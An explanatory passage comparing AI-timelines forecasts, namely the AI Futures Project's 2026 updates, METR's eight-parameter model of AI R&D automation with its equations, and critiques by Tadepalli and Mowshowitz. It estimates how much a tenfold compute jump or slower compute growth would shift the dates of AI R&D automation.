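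In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles are January 2027 and April 2030, so a compute slowdown after 2030 would barely affect his forecast. It would matter more to Lifland's, which has a 90th percentile of October 2070. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explains that slower growth in compute and staff is one reason the late end of these forecasts extends so far. If AI doesn't automate coding while compute is growing fast, doing so may take decades more.

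The August version has the Epoch Capabilities Index rising by 15 points a year and assumes that each tenfold increase in training compute adds a constant number of points. If that number is 9, as Ho and colleagues' results imply, a quick estimate is that a one-off tenfold jump would save about seven months, not counting any effect on research.

### METR's simpler model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from February 2026, reduces the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model to eight. It consists of two equations:

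dS/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E ÷ (C × S))^v)

S is software efficiency, C is compute, L is the number of human researchers and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. When f is 0.9, people do only a tenth of the tasks, so each researcher gets through ten times as much work. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v determines how quickly the share rises after that. The exponents α and ζ measure how much labor and compute help, respectively, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

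METR assumes that software was improving fivefold a year in January 2026, and that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then about twofold, and more slowly after that. The median forecast for when AI will be able to do more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. METR deliberately left out several things that could bring the date forward, including AI with better research judgment than any human.

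METR varied the other parameters but gave compute a single path. With every parameter in the middle of its range, the equations give a date of about early 2033, close to METR's median. Changing only compute moves it a long way:

| Compute | Date of 99% automation |
|---|---|
| METR's path | early 2033 |
| Ten times larger from January 2026, same growth afterward | about 2030 |
| Half the growth rate on a logarithmic scale (1.6-fold a year at first) | about 2040 |

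These calculations are approximate and use one set of parameters, and the results would vary considerably across METR's full range. Still, the tenfold jump saves about three years, much more than 17 months, because METR expects compute to grow much less than fivefold a year, so the jump replaces more years of growth.

In METR's model, halving the growth of compute roughly doubles the wait, from seven years to 14, which roughly matches the rule from Whitfill and colleagues. The model also includes human researchers and AI assistants, but compute has the larger exponent, about three-quarters of the total in the middle of METR's range.

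Software assumptions can matter even more. According to METR, the AI Futures Model's date for the Automated Coder could move from 2028 to 2049 depending on one parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. That 21-year shift is larger than any plausible difference in the size of one company's cluster would cause.

### The update of November 2026

On November 10, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward again, mainly because METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. That roughly means a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without it. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to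 automate all white-collar work before 2028.

They estimate that AI has sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Even in Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of reaching that figure by November was less than 4%. When they kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. A year earlier, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had made nearly the opposite correction, moving full coding automation three to five years later than in the group's previous model, largely because the forecasters had come to expect less help from AI before that point.

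In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) criticizes the update on compute, pointing out that under Greenblatt's formula, doubling Anthropic's experiment compute relative to its trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. At that speed, a capability 24 months away would arrive in about 19. The more of the acceleration came from extra chips, the less reason there is to expect it to cause further acceleration.

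Tadepalli also cites a survey in which OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best current AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates from this that AI makes them about 1.3 times as fast, far below the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. The two companies may differ, and the survey understates the gain over having no AI at all because GPT-5.2 was already useful.

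Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position in between. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

If the November forecast is right, it is almost too late for a new cluster to make a difference. A company that started building in December 2026 and matched Colossus 1's build time of 122 days would have its first chips running in April 2027, and would then need weeks or months to train a model. The cluster could bring a milestone due in late 2027 forward by a few months at most. If METR's date of 2032 is right, there would be enough time for the cluster to save as many months as it can.
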